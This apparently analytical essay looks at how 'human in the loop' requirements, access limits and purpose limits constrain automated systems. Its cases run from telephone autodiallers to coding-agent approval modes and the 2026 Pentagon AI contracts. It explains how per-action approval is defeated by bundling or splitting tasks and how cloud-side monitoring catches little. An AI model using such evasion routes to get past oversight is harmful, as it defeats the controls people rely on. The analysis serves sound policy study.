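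In August 2021, a New York federal court held in *Kuch v. PHH Mortgage* that HCI might be an autodialler after all. TCPAWorld's *Click to Dial on the Ropes* attributes this to how the parties argued the case, since neither discussed number generators and PHH named its expert witness too late. PHH still won because Kuch had consented to the calls. Kuch had apparently told the company not to use an autodialler, but the court held that someone who consents to calls cannot exclude one method of making them.

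In January 2026, requiring a human click before each call again helped a debt collector in court. Portfolio Recovery Associates had called Gail Wofford hundreds of times using a LiveVox system that required a person to launch each call. Wofford compared LiveVox's platform to a car that could go 120 miles per hour. In *Wofford v. Portfolio Recovery Associates* (2026), the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California replied that LiveVox had fitted this customer's car with a governor, a device that limited it to 60. Troutman, in *NICE WIN!*, warns against reading too much into the ruling because Wofford had neither a lawyer nor an expert to examine the system.

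The comparison with a car is apt, but it did not help Wofford, because a driver whose car has a speed governor can still make the same trip hundreds of times, given enough time.

The court treated the separate ban on artificial voices differently. That ban depends on what happened in the call, not on what the equipment could do, so a company can't avoid it by having someone click first. But the person called has to prove what happened, and Wofford had no recordings because a child had erased the answering machine.

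Even that ban did not apply in a case where the recipient had to click. Troutman reports in *ODDBALL* (2026) that the Ninth Circuit found no violation when Republican campaigners sent video messages to voters' phones, because a video played only if the voter tapped its thumbnail.

### What the clicker agents changed

Clicker agents made calling only slightly more expensive. At the invented rate used earlier for a human click (five seconds at $20 an hour), the clicking for 10,000 calls takes about 14 hours and costs $278. Two people could do this in a day, and Allied was already paying closer agents to talk to whoever answered.

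The click also tied the number of calls to the hours people worked. Nobody could start HCI in the evening and leave it calling all night, and a company that wanted twice as many calls needed twice as many clicks. Debts can be worth hundreds or thousands of dollars, so debt collectors could afford to pay people to click.

Clicking did not add judgement about whether to make a call. In the district court's description, the clicker agents' only task was to click on the numbers in front of them. They did not speak to the people they called, and the court didn't ask whether they could refuse to call someone. If Meier was right about whose phone it was, agents clicked on the wrong man's number about 77 times in a month.

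### Reviewers who change the legal category

A system can also fall outside a legal definition because a person reviews its output at the end. *Humans in the Loop* (Crootof, Kaminski and Price, 2023) gives an example from medicine. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has to clear or approve many medical devices before sale, including some software, which takes developers time and money. A 2016 law exempts certain software that advises health professionals, if its designers intend the professionals to review the basis for the advice and not rely primarily on the advice itself.

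Duke University's Sepsis Watch warns hospital staff that a patient may have a life-threatening reaction to infection. Its developers worked with regulators to make sure it qualified for this category. A doctor who checks such a warning may well catch mistakes. But Crootof and colleagues point out that the exemption depends on the designer's intention, not on whether the software needs a human to function. A hospital can therefore use an exempt product even if its doctors accept every warning.

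In January 2026, the FDA issued new guidance on the exemption, *Clinical Decision Support Software*. It partly relaxes the agency's earlier approach, according to the Reason Foundation's *Comments to the Department of Health and Human Services*, which favour faster adoption of medical AI. Software may give specific advice about a patient and remain exempt if it supports professional judgement and lets the professional review the reasoning. Price, who co-wrote *Humans in the Loop*, thinks the law already expects too much of such reviewers. Price argues that policymakers should rely less on individual clinicians to make AI safe, according to the Regulatory Review's *Improving Regulatory Oversight of Medical AI* (2026).

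Similarly, European data protection law puts extra duties on organisations that make important decisions about people "solely" by automated means. Some scholars think organisations can avoid those duties by adding even a nominal human reviewer. But the official guidelines require a reviewer with the authority and competence to change the decision, so someone who only clicks before each action would not qualify.

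A law that applies only to the last step leaves a gap, even if a competent person reviews that step. Crootof and colleagues cite the legal scholars Reuben Binns and Michael Veale, who warn that automated steps earlier in the process may escape the law. For example, software might give a loan applicant a poor score, and a bank employee might then make a real decision with little information except the score. The EU's Court of Justice narrowed this gap in December 2023, in a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA. It held that producing a score can itself be an automated decision if the lender relies heavily on it.

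Yew and colleagues predict the same tactic under the EU AI Act, but it looks weak for most products. The Act's definition lists "recommendations" among the things an AI system produces, which counts against a company's argument that software has no autonomy if it only advises a person.

### AI companies let software approve

AI agents again raise the question of whether a human should have to click before every action, because they can take hundreds of actions in one task. Claude Code, Anthropic's agent for writing software, used to ask its user for permission before changing any file or running any command. Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* acknowledged in March 2026 that this kept users from giving the agent a large task and walking away.

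Anthropic has since reversed the default for most subscribers. Its *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) explains that a second AI system now checks each action, allowing safe ones and blocking dangerous ones. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user. Anthropic announced in October that most of its other Claude apps would follow. Large organisations and customers who build on its models could at first choose whether to switch.

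OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, has a similar feature called Auto-review, which, according to Osmani's *Agentic Autonomy Levels*, leaves the final approval of certain actions to a separate reviewer agent. OpenAI's usage policies still require human review of high-stakes decisions, so a customer may let an agent edit code unattended but may not let it refuse someone a mortgage without that review.

Anthropic bases its case for the change on how people respond to repeated permission requests. Claude Code users approve 97% of these requests. Most commands are harmless, so the high approval rate alone doesn't show carelessness. To test whether people notice dangerous commands, Anthropic had 1,053 paid testers use the agent for a coding task and, partway through, replaced one of the normal requests with a clearly dangerous command.

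Testers refused only 143 of 1,053 dangerous commands, or 13.6%, while the automatic check blocked 937 of them, or 89%. Testers refused about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session but only about 5% after 50 or more requests.

The testers were not working on their own projects, so they had less to lose than real users. Anthropic also benefits when customers let its agent run for longer. But neither fact easily explains the decline within sessions, which is what one would expect if people stop reading requests that are nearly always harmless.

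By June 2026, almost half of those who ran Claude Code from a command line had written a rule that approved some commands in advance, so they no longer had to click for each one. Many of these rules let the agent run any program in a language such as Python. Even if the provider requires a click for every command, a user can bundle many actions into one program, which is the opposite of splitting a task. A single approved program can send 10,000 messages. To prevent this, the provider has to count effects, such as messages sent, rather than commands.

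People review larger decisions more carefully. When Claude Code presents a plan for a whole task, users reject it 39% of the time, compared with 3% for individual requests. The gap suggests that users read plans before answering, but it doesn't measure how well they spot danger, because some may reject a plan when they prefer another design.

Experienced users seem to approve fewer actions individually but still supervise the agent. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports that new users let the agent run without approvals in about 20% of sessions, compared with over 40% for people with 750 sessions behind them. The experienced users also interrupt the agent in about 9% of turns, compared with 5% for new users. One engineer in Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production* no longer approves individual actions when writing code, but still checks the agent's reviews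 of colleagues' work before it posts them.

All these figures concern people who want to protect themselves from an agent's mistakes. Preventing misuse is harder, because the person clicking may be the one misusing the agent. A fraudster, for example, will approve every request even after reading it carefully.

### A click, a decision or an accountable person

Rules that call for "a human in the loop" can require only a click. They may instead require a decision by someone who understands what they are approving and can refuse, or a person who answers for the result whether or not they approved each step.

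A required click still slows down a user who splits a task, since more steps mean more clicks. Crootof and colleagues include "friction" among nine roles that a human in the loop might play, and clicker agents filled this role. The friction lasts only as long as the provider can stop users from bundling several actions under one click and can tell a person's click from a program's.

Requiring a person to make a decision costs much more than requiring a click. If someone spent two minutes considering each of Allied's 10,000 daily calls, the work would take 333 hours a day, require about 42 people, and cost $6,667. A law can specify what kind of person must make the decision. Colorado, for example, requires "meaningful human review" when government agencies use facial recognition to make decisions with legal effects, and the reviewers must have training and the authority to alter the decision.

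But splitting a task can defeat even a conscientious reviewer, who may see only part of it. A reviewer who sees a single 30-second clip from a railway station has no reason to object, but might refuse if shown a map of everywhere one woman went that day. Requiring a human decision therefore still works when tasks are split only if the decision covers the whole task and the reviewer is willing to refuse. Reviewers may be unwilling to refuse if the user hires them and can dismiss them.

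Holding a person accountable for the result works best when tasks can be split, because that person is responsible for the total whether the work takes five steps or 5,000. But this requires a law that makes the result unlawful. Although Allied was easy to identify and sue, it wasn't liable under the autodialler ban because the ban concerned its equipment rather than the result.

In a Missouri case from August 2026, a woman who had asked a basement repair company for a quote said that it kept messaging her after she told it to stop. The National Law Review's *NOT AN AUTODIALER* (2026) reports that the court dismissed her autodialler claim, because the company already had her number and hadn't generated it, but let her go ahead with her claim that it had ignored her request to stop. The second claim doesn't depend on whether a machine, a clicker agent or the company's owner sent the messages.

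Companies can also try to choose who is blamed. Crootof and colleagues use Madeleine Elish's term "moral crumple zone" for a person who absorbs responsibility for a system they could hardly control, as the front of a car absorbs a crash. If the law holds the clicker agent responsible, a company can hire another one after each lawsuit. Holding the company itself responsible prevents it from avoiding liability this way.

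A stalker working alone cannot shift the blame to anyone else. A provider that requires a responsible person's name can trace the stalker's account, but only once someone has a reason to investigate it.

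## Cloud servers but not weapons: the 2026 Pentagon contracts

A company that sells AI to a military can limit automation without requiring a person to click anything, by keeping its model on cloud servers and off the weapons. The reasoning is that a drone with no model on board can't use that model to decide whom to kill. In February 2026, Anthropic rejected such an arrangement as inadequate, and OpenAI signed a contract with the US military that relies on one.

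The dispute began in January, when the Department of War (the Trump administration's name for the Pentagon) announced that it would write "any lawful use" into its AI contracts. As LexBlog explains, it wanted suppliers' usage policies to impose no limits beyond those in statutes. Anthropic, whose Claude models were the first on the military's classified networks, refused to drop two restrictions, on mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. The Decoder's *Inside the Anthropic-Pentagon breakdown* reports that Pete Hegseth, who heads the department, set a deadline of 5:01 p.m. on Friday 27 February, and that when it passed without a deal, he declared Anthropic a "supply chain risk" and told military contractors to cut ties with it. The government had never before given that label to an American company. OpenAI finished its own agreement that night, accepting "all lawful purposes"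 but keeping the right to build in technical safeguards.

Courts have since disagreed about the label. A California judge found it to be unlawful retaliation, according to Kelley (2026), in *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’*, but in September an appeals court in Washington upheld it in a parallel case by two votes to one, as Stanciuc (2026), in *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic*, reported. Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear that case, and on 20 November it was still waiting for an answer, according to Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*

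### Why OpenAI thinks the cloud is enough

In military computing, the *edge* is the far end of a network, such as the computer aboard a drone. The *cloud* is the data centres behind it. OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) uses this distinction to argue that the contract can't lead to fully autonomous weapons:

1. A fully autonomous weapon needs a model running at the edge, on the weapon itself.
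2. The contract allows OpenAI's models only in the cloud.
3. So OpenAI's models can't power a fully autonomous weapon.

The first premise is that an autonomous weapon must run its AI on board. Dorf on Law's *Thanks to Anthropic for Exposing the Trump/Hegseth Plans for Mass Surveillance* (2026) gives this some support. It points out that autonomous weapons react faster than remote-controlled ones and don't depend on links that can fail or that an enemy can jam. But these advantages don't show that running on board is necessary. A weapon that lost its link on one mission in ten would be worse, but it could still kill without a human decision on the other nine.

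The conclusion also depends on whether "powering" a weapon means running inside it or supplying answers that it relies on. A cloud-only rule prevents the first by definition, but a model in the cloud could still do the second, even from another continent.

OpenAI doesn't rely on the location of its servers alone. It lists several other safeguards:

- It runs its own "safety stack", which includes classifiers (programs that check how people are using the model), and it can update them.
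- It won't supply models with their "guardrails off" or without safety training.
- OpenAI engineers and safety researchers with security clearances work alongside the government.
- The contract contains a clause on weapons, and OpenAI can terminate the agreement if the government breaks its terms.

### A gradient between cloud and drone

Anthropic had already considered a cloud-only arrangement during its talks with the Pentagon. The Atlantic's *Inside Anthropic’s killer-robot dispute with the Pentagon* reports that someone suggested settling the weapons question by keeping Claude in the cloud, where it could pull together intelligence before an operation but would make no decisions to kill. According to a source familiar with the negotiations, Anthropic replied that the boundary between the cloud and weapons is "less a wall and more of a gradient". Drones can now belong to mesh networks,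 which pass signals between machines and can include cloud data centres. The drones can operate alone if necessary, but the military will want to keep them connected to the most powerful models for as long as it can.

The Pentagon is also moving the cloud closer to the fighting. This is one aim of its Joint Warfighting Cloud Capability programme, according to the Ukrainian outlet Hvylya, which quotes The Atlantic. The source argued that if a model in Virginia makes battlefield decisions, keeping it out of the war zone is "a distinction without much difference".

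This account comes from one unnamed person and probably reflects Anthropic's side. Its technical claim is easier to assess than its description of the talks. An army can put servers in places between a data centre in Virginia and a chip in a drone, such as a regional base, a ship or a command vehicle. OpenAI's published terms rule out "edge devices" without defining them, so it isn't clear whether they rule out a server in a command vehicle. The EU's ban on live facial recognition similarly leaves "significant delay" undefined, though the Commission has offered a rule of thumb.

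Running the model on a distant server also doesn't address the reason Anthropic gave for its refusal. According to The Decoder, Anthropic thought its models weren't yet reliable enough for autonomous weapons, but it didn't rule out such weapons permanently and offered to work with the Pentagon on improving the models. A model that mistakes an ambulance for a troop carrier would make the same mistake on a server in Virginia, and a poor connection may give it worse information to judge by.

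### Four stages of an attack

Armies already divide an attack into stages, which American officers call the kill chain, and assign them to different people and machines. A military customer therefore has to do very little extra work to split the task. The table uses four simplified stages and shows which of them need a large AI model on the weapon.

| Stage | The work | Does it need a large model on board? |
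|---|---|---|
| Detection | Find possible targets in pictures, radar or radio signals | No, if the sensors can send their data to a server |
| Selection | Decide which of them to attack | Only if the weapon has to choose among new targets after losing contact |
| Planning | Choose the weapon, the route and the time | No, except for changes of plan after losing contact |
| Firing | Release the weapon and steer it to the target | No, though the final steering needs some software on board |

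The Pentagon's Directive 3000.09 defines autonomous weapons as those that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator. This definition depends on whether a person steps in between activation and attack, regardless of where the computer is.

Suppose a drone sends a picture to a data centre 10,000 kilometres away, by satellite and then by cable. The round trip takes about half a second through a high-orbit satellite and another tenth of a second through the cable. If the model needs two seconds to answer, the reply arrives after 2.6 seconds. A drone flying at 30 metres per second travels 78 metres in that time, so the cloud model can't steer it into a moving car. But that task doesn't require a model from OpenAI, since heat-seeking missiles have followed moving targets since the 1950s with far simpler equipment.

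A delay of 2.6 seconds is often short enough for choosing a target. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, gave Pirate Wires the example of defence against missiles from space, where the whole engagement lasts 90 seconds. AI might have to tell a decoy from a real missile and pick the weapon to use against it. At 2.6 seconds each, a model in the cloud could answer 34 such questions in a row in that time. If the system fired on those answers with no person involved, it would be an autonomous weapon, even though the model ran in a data centre. Michael says that Anthropic was open to this use because people can't react in time. A general-purpose model may be a poor choice for the job, and the link would have to be very dependable. The example still counts against OpenAI's first premise, which allows no exceptions.

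The premise also fails under jamming if the army can do the analysis beforehand. A cloud model could study satellite pictures overnight and produce a list of 200 targets with coordinates and images. In the morning, each drone could take off with one entry and a small image-matching program, and would need no connection. This works against bridges and hangars but works badly against a convoy, which will have moved on by the time the drone arrives.

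An army could also ask the cloud model to write the drone's software, or to label pictures for training a smaller model for the drone. This resembles the tactic that Yew and colleagues predict under the EU AI Act. OpenAI's published terms keep its models off the weapon, but they don't do the same for code or training data that those models produce.

OpenAI's first premise is therefore true only of weapons that have to choose among unexpected targets after losing contact and need a large model's judgement to do it. These weapons are important because an army has the most reason to want autonomy when its enemy has good jamming equipment. A cloud-only rule keeps OpenAI's models out of them, but the rule will prevent less as military networks become harder to jam.

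Some specialists worry more about the stages that would run outside the drone anyway. In *The Pentagon/Anthropic Clash Over Military AI Guardrails*, Dorsey, Schwarz and colleagues (2026) point out that decision-support systems, which advise people on whom or what to attack, are less regulated than autonomous weapons. In *Autonomous Weapons 101 + Dario v Hegseth*, Schneider interviews Michael Horowitz, who oversaw the office that rewrote the Pentagon's directive, and sums up the real danger as generals who trust their dashboards too much. Those dashboards can run in the cloud, so a cloud-only rule does not restrict them.

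### What the weapons clause forbids

If an army can use a cloud model for most of an attack, the purposes that the contract rules out matter more. The contract lets the Pentagon use OpenAI's system "for all lawful purposes", consistent with applicable law, operational requirements and established safety protocols. Under the weapons clause, the system "will not be used to independently direct autonomous weapons" where "law, regulation, or Department policy requires human control". It also may not take over other high-stakes decisions that those rules require a person to approve. The contract also cites the directive as requiring tests of AI in autonomous and semi-autonomous systems under realistic conditions.

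OpenAI announced the clause with a much broader principle, "No use of OpenAI technology to direct autonomous weapons systems." The principle has no exceptions, but the clause applies only where another rule already requires human control. Directive 3000.09 requires "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", which need not mean that a person approves each shot. If the Pentagon approves a weapon that picks its own targets and decides that this level of judgment is appropriate, the clause might not forbid anything. OpenAI would then depend on its technical safeguards to keep its promise.

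Sarah Shoker, who led OpenAI's geopolitics team until June 2025, objects to the word "direct". According to The Decoder, she thinks it allows a model to be part of an autonomous weapon as long as something else makes the final decision. The word "independently" is even less restrictive, since a nominal human reviewer might be enough to satisfy it.

A contract term that permits "all lawful purposes" has its own weakness. *On AI Red Lines in Defense Contracts* explains that a customer doesn't breach it by doing something only arguably illegal, and that few things in national security are definitely illegal because courts have decided so few cases. The Pentagon can also change its regulations more or less whenever it likes.

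OpenAI states that the contract refers to surveillance and weapons policies as they exist today, so later changes won't loosen it. The published excerpt only partly supports this. It gives the directive's date in the sentence about testing, but gives no date in the words about human control. A court might read those words as tied to today's policy or as allowing for later changes, and the unpublished parts of the contract might settle the question.

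Brad Carson, a former under secretary of the Army, said of the text, "I'm not confident in the language at all" (The Intercept, 2026), though his doubts mostly concerned the terms on domestic surveillance. He also co-founded a political group that Anthropic partly funds.

*The Pentagon Has a Big Tech Problem* (Toh and Mullins, 2026) reports the Pentagon's case for lawful-use terms, with Michael arguing that the military's rules can't be in the hands of one company. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, similarly said that OpenAI wanted to design a safe system but did not want a say over particular lawful operations. This is a serious argument, because voters can remove a government but not Altman. But anyone who accepts it should expect the contract to allow whatever weapons the government makes lawful, which is hard to reconcile with OpenAI's assurance that its models will never power autonomous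 weapons.

### Blocking a use or watching it

An access limit can block a use by making it technically impossible, or it can keep the model where the supplier can observe how the customer uses it and withdraw the service if something is wrong. Either can happen without the other. For example, a model on a drone could refuse many orders without its supplier learning about them, and a supplier could watch its cloud model carry out every order.

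The four stages show that cloud-only deployment blocks fairly little, although OpenAI's argument about edge devices relies on blocking. A better argument for cloud-only deployment is that it lets the supplier observe how the model is used. Once an army has copied a model onto 1,000 drones, the supplier has as little control over it as over a model published for download. Keeping the model on a server avoids this loss of control.

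On a classified network, though, the supplier may see very little, because most of its staff have no access and another company may run the servers. Claude reached the military's classified systems through Palantir, a contractor that builds data software for governments. After American forces captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, in January 2026, Scientific American reports, an Anthropic executive had to ask Palantir whether the raid had involved Claude. The model was in the cloud, as a cloud-only rule would require, but Anthropic still couldn't see for itself whether it had been used. Even asking may harm a supplier, since according to Pirate Wires the aftermath of the raid was the real "trigger point" in the talks between Anthropic and the Pentagon.

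Anthropic had more success with blocking because it trains Claude to refuse some tasks. According to Stanciuc, the appeals court noted that these restrictions had more than once stopped Claude from doing what government users asked. The refusals are part of the model and don't depend on the cloud, so they would also have worked on a laptop in the field, at least until somebody altered the model.

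OpenAI has negotiated more visibility into how its models are used than Anthropic seems to have had. It says it will be able to "independently verify" that nobody crosses its red lines, using classifiers and staff with security clearances. How well this works depends on facts that neither OpenAI nor the Pentagon has published, such as how many requests the staff may read. Suppose users send 100,000 requests a day and ten cleared employees can each read 200. The employees would see 2% of the requests, so catching violations would depend almost entirely on whether the classifiers pick out the right ones. A classifier may have trouble when a planner asks the model only for a list of bridges and the drones that use the list come from another company.

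The power to withdraw is the most certain of the benefits, since OpenAI can end the contract if the government breaks it. An army whose model runs on its own drones doesn't face the risk of losing access in this way. That risk matters to the Pentagon. The headline of Ma (2026), *Top Pentagon official recalls the ‘whoa moment’*, describes defence leaders realising how indispensable Anthropic was and seeing the risk of losing access to it.

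But a supplier needs grounds to use this power, and the weapons clause gives OpenAI few. A use that is lawful and consistent with Pentagon policy isn't a breach, even if OpenAI's staff can see it clearly. Observing a customer helps much more when the contract also contains a purpose limit that the customer might break.

The Pentagon can also switch suppliers. *The Pentagon can stop buying Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) explains that even the California ruling in Anthropic's favour left the Pentagon free to stop using Claude. By September, Michael said that 90% of the classified AI workload had moved away from Anthropic, according to *Top Pentagon official dismisses viral AI warning from an Anthropic researcher* (Constantin, 2026). The rest may be harder to move, since Toh and Mullins wrote in October that it was still unclear whether the Pentagon had found an adequate replacement. Even so, OpenAI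 has seen a supplier lose business after refusing the Pentagon.

### The contracts that The Intercept obtained

In September 2026 journalists published some of the contract documents. *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (Biddle, 2026) describes more than 400 pages, many heavily redacted, which The Intercept obtained through a freedom of information lawsuit. They cover the Pentagon's July 2025 agreements with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI, each worth up to $200 million, and later amendments. The companies agreed to build prototypes for uses including logistics, intelligence, "warfighting" and automated decision-making.

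All four agreements contain an "information sharing" provision that sets up a two-way exchange, so suppliers may learn more about military uses than their public statements suggest. But Sophia Goodfriend, a Cambridge researcher who studies AI in war, concluded from the records that company engineers are working "in lockstep" with the department on systems for surveillance, targeting and killing. OpenAI counts its security-cleared engineers as a safeguard, but if those engineers also have to make the targeting software work, they are checking their own project.

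The companies also had to supply "risk forecasting", or predictions of the dangers their future models might pose. According to the contracts, the leading AI companies have advanced skill at this. Heidy Khlaaf, chief scientist at the AI Now Institute and a former safety engineer at OpenAI, called that claim dubious.

The most disputed document concerns refusals. The Intercept's *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* (2026) reports that the Pentagon wanted a special version of OpenAI's technology with "minimal refusal rates". According to a Chinese account of the story, 凤凰网's *美国防部被曝要求OpenAI提供特别版AI，对军事指令“拒绝率最低”* (2026), the phrase appears in amendment P00003, and a separate document that both sides signed on 6 February shows OpenAI agreeing to that amendment. OpenAI says that the released text was an early draft, that it rejected the phrase, and that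 the signed contract doesn't contain it. But The Intercept had asked only for final contracts, and none of the released files was marked "draft". A government lawyer first confirmed that the document was the signed version in force, then withdrew the confirmation a few hours later, after The Intercept had contacted OpenAI. A Pentagon spokesman later said that the phrase appears in no current contract with OpenAI.

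Although the phrase comes from a rejected draft, it shows what the customer wanted. It is also ambiguous. A model can refuse less often because it has stopped mistaking ordinary military questions for dangerous ones, which OpenAI could offer without removing any guardrail, or because it does whatever a soldier asks. Either version could run entirely on cloud servers and comply with the ban on edge devices.

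The draft also points to a conflict within the agreement that OpenAI announced three weeks later. *How OpenAI got comfortable with the Pentagon using ChatGPT* (Albergotti, 2026) reports that when the Pentagon asked for "all lawful uses" of ChatGPT on its GenAI.mil platform, it meant that OpenAI could impose no moral or technical restrictions of its own. In the classified agreement, OpenAI accepted nearly the same wording but says it kept full discretion over its safety stack. These terms conflict if a classifier blocks a lawful request, and the published excerpts don't settle which one takes precedence.

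## Purpose limits and innocent-looking steps

Keeping a model on cloud servers doesn't stop an analyst from using it to follow an American's movements. To prevent that, OpenAI's agreement with the Pentagon relies on a purpose limit that bans domestic surveillance.

Purpose limits should work better than access limits when users split tasks. If only live video is banned, a user who sends 30-second clips can truthfully say that they never sent live video. A ban on tracking people prohibits the harm itself, so it covers clips used for tracking without being rewritten. Someone who tracks a former partner in 3,000 small steps can't truthfully deny tracking anyone, since they had the same aim at every step.

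That settles whether the user broke the rule, but an AI supplier trying to detect a violation sees requests and has to infer the aim behind them.

### A profile of a protester

Imagine that a property developer hires a security firm to deal with demonstrations against a building project. The firm wants a profile of one protester, Ana, showing where she lives, when she is out and whom she meets. Its AI supplier forbids profiling people without their consent. The firm makes three requests:

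1. Translate 40 social media posts from Portuguese into English.
2. Match 300 names on a public petition with a purchased list of addresses, allowing for spelling mistakes.
3. Condense six pages of notes about a person into one page, in date order.

Every request breaks the supplier's rule, because the firm is using it to build the profile. But a language student could send the first, a charity tidying its mailing list the second, and a social worker the third.

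The supplier could look for customers who do all three. Suppose it has 100,000 customers, of whom ten are profiling protesters. In a given month, 20% of the others ask for translations, 5% for address matching and 40% for summaries of notes. If these habits are independent of each other, the number of innocent customers who do all three is

99,990 × 0.2 × 0.05 × 0.4 = about 400.

The types of task are weak evidence of purpose, because a supplier that flagged everyone with this pattern would be right about only 10 customers out of 410, or 2.4%. Suppose the supplier also checks whether the same person's name appears in all three requests, and that this happens with only one in 100 of the innocent customers. It then flags 14 customers and is right about ten of them. A shared name is much stronger evidence, but it isn't proof, because the other four might include Ana's lawyer and a journalist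 writing about her.

The firm can also write the summary by hand, since that is the request most likely to expose the firm and the easiest to do without AI.

If the firm gives the translation to one employee and the address matching to another, without telling them why, neither has the forbidden aim. A rule that binds each user separately might not cover either employee, so it works better to bind the customer as an organisation, because the manager who assigned the work knew its purpose.

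A user's aim can also change over time. An employee might translate Ana's posts out of curiosity and decide a month later to profile her. The translation would have broken no rule when the employee requested it. A user may also have more than one aim at once. A police force might study a demonstration's organisers both to plan road closures and to learn who they are, and a policy that simply forbids profiling leaves open whether it applies when profiling is not the main aim.

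### Whose purpose counts in the EU

The EU AI Act avoids some of these problems by starting with the provider, roughly the company that develops a system and puts it on the market. The Act relies on the term *intended purpose*, which comes from EU product safety law. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) explain that this means the use the provider intends, as specified in its instructions, sales materials, statements and technical documentation. A customer's secret plans don't affect it. The Act has a separate term, "reasonably foreseeable misuse", for predictable uses outside the intended purpose.

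Most of the Act's duties apply only to high-risk systems, and a system usually counts as high-risk because its intended purpose is on a list of uses in eight areas, including employment, law enforcement and essential services. The provider has to decide whether a system is high-risk before selling it, so the classification doesn't depend on whether anyone has used it for that purpose yet. A system that rates companies' creditworthiness from their accounts is not high-risk, but one that rates individuals normally is, even if the software is almost the same. A provider can't avoid the category just by requiring a person to take part, because human involvement doesn't change a system's purpose.

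Some systems for listed uses are exempt from the category because they do only narrow or preparatory work, such as finding duplicate job applications. A system that profiles people never qualifies for this exemption.

The Commission's draft guidelines favour stricter treatment of systems with mixed purposes. Where the high-risk list covers systems that evaluate people, it includes a system even if that is only one of its purposes. The credit-scoring rules exempt fraud detection only when it is the system's main purpose, according to DLA Piper's *EU Commission draft guidelines on classification of "high-risk" AI systems* (2026).

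Under the draft, the European Commission would also assess several AI systems as one if together they materially influence a decision about someone. The same would apply to AI agents that work through linked actions. A recruitment company couldn't avoid the high-risk category by using one program to extract applicants' experience, another to score it and a third to sort the scores. Parts that are genuinely separable and don't feed into the decision could still be exempt.

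Purpose limits work best for products that do one job. A general-purpose model has no single job because its developers don't train it for any specific task, as Wang and colleagues point out. Agents make the problem worse. Gardhouse and colleagues argue that agents are so adaptable that it is hard to determine in advance where people will use them. For example, a personnel manager might ask an agent to deal with a crowded inbox, and the agent might rank the job applicants it finds there, even though neither the provider nor the manager meant to create a recruitment tool.

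### Can a usage policy disclaim a high-risk use?

A provider might try to avoid high-risk duties by writing "not for recruitment" in its terms. Some providers were already adding such restrictions before the Commission published its draft, according to CEE Legal Matters' *How AI's 'Intended Purpose' Could Define Companies' EU Regulatory Burden*. Dessislava Savova, a partner at the law firm Clifford Chance, says in the article that providers could distinguish designing a system for a high-risk use from merely not preventing that use. Regulators might reply that a provider whose policy allows a high-risk use has accepted it as one of the system's functions.

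Under its May 2026 draft, the Commission would treat high-risk uses as part of a system's intended purpose if the provider presents the system as useful for almost anything and doesn't consistently exclude those uses. Excluding them in the terms of service isn't enough if the provider promotes them elsewhere. For example, a system would be high-risk if its terms ban recruitment but its advertisements show a manager using it to rank applicants. DLA Piper reads this as creating a presumption that broadly marketed systems are high-risk, and points out that many providers advertise their products for recruitment and public-sector decisions.

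Borak's *Draft EU guidelines could classify more AI systems as high-risk, industry warns* (2026) reported that business groups objected before the consultation closed in July. In September, the software trade association BSA made its case in *Draft Guidelines on Classification of High-Risk Systems Abandon AI Act's Risk-Based Approach* (2026). BSA argues that the draft turns a test of purpose into a test of capability, because no provider can prevent every foreseeable high-risk use of a general-purpose system. It also objects to assessing combined systems as a whole, since a company that sells a harmless component could be given duties because of what a stranger builds with it.

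BSA's first objection partly misreads the Commission, which wants providers to describe their limits "clearly, concretely, and coherently" in all their materials, not to make every excluded use impossible. But there is a tension in the draft, which places foreseeable misuse outside a system's intended purpose and then treats foreseeability as a reason to count a use as intended.

The digital rights group CDT Europe wants the opposite changes. CADE's *CDT Europe calls for revisions to the European Commission's draft guidance* reports that the group wants no exemption for any system that materially influences decisions. The group also thinks some of the draft's examples wrongly suggest that human oversight can take a system out of the high-risk category. The guidance won't be binding, and neither are the Commission's guidelines on prohibited practices.

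Even where a disclaimer works, it may only shift the legal duties to the customer. Under Article 25 of the Act, anyone who changes a system's intended purpose so that it becomes high-risk takes on the provider's duties. Barry Scannell, a partner at the law firm William Fry, called these provisions a potential "massive time bomb". In a hypothetical case from CEE Legal Matters, Microsoft forbids the use of its Copilot assistant to screen job applications, but one employee of a customer does so anyway. The customer might then become the provider of a high-risk system without its managers knowing. A provider that neglects its duties can be fined up to 15 million euros or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

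The original provider normally has to help the new one comply by supplying documentation and technical access. But Gardhouse and colleagues note that this duty doesn't apply if the original provider "clearly specified" that nobody should adapt its system for high-risk use. Providers therefore have a reason to forbid uses in their terms that they make no effort to prevent. The Commission's demand that advertising match the terms at least makes it harder to profit from a use while disclaiming it.

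### "Intentionally" and "deliberate"

The surveillance clause in OpenAI's agreement concerns the customer's purpose rather than the supplier's. The version OpenAI published on 28 February 2026 ruled out "unconstrained monitoring" of Americans' private information, but tied this ban to a list of existing laws. On 2 March OpenAI announced two additions. The first bars anyone from "intentionally" using the system for domestic surveillance of "U.S. persons and nationals". The second states the Pentagon's understanding that this prohibits "deliberate tracking, surveillance, or monitoring", including with commercially acquired personal data. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) quotes Altman admitting that OpenAI's attempt to calm the dispute had "looked opportunistic and sloppy".

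The amendment is stronger in one respect than OpenAI's own principle, which rules out only *mass* domestic surveillance. The amendment omits the word "mass", so deliberately tracking a single American would appear to violate it.

Critics focused on the words "intentionally" and "deliberate". A former Pentagon official who had worked on military AI told The Intercept that the wording was a "get out of jail free card". American intelligence agencies describe much of their collection of Americans' messages as "incidental". Techdirt explains that this means the agency was targeting a foreigner and collected an American's messages along with the foreigner's, not that it did so by accident. Tech Policy Press and EFF, a digital rights group, both warn that a ban on deliberate surveillance may not cover this practice.

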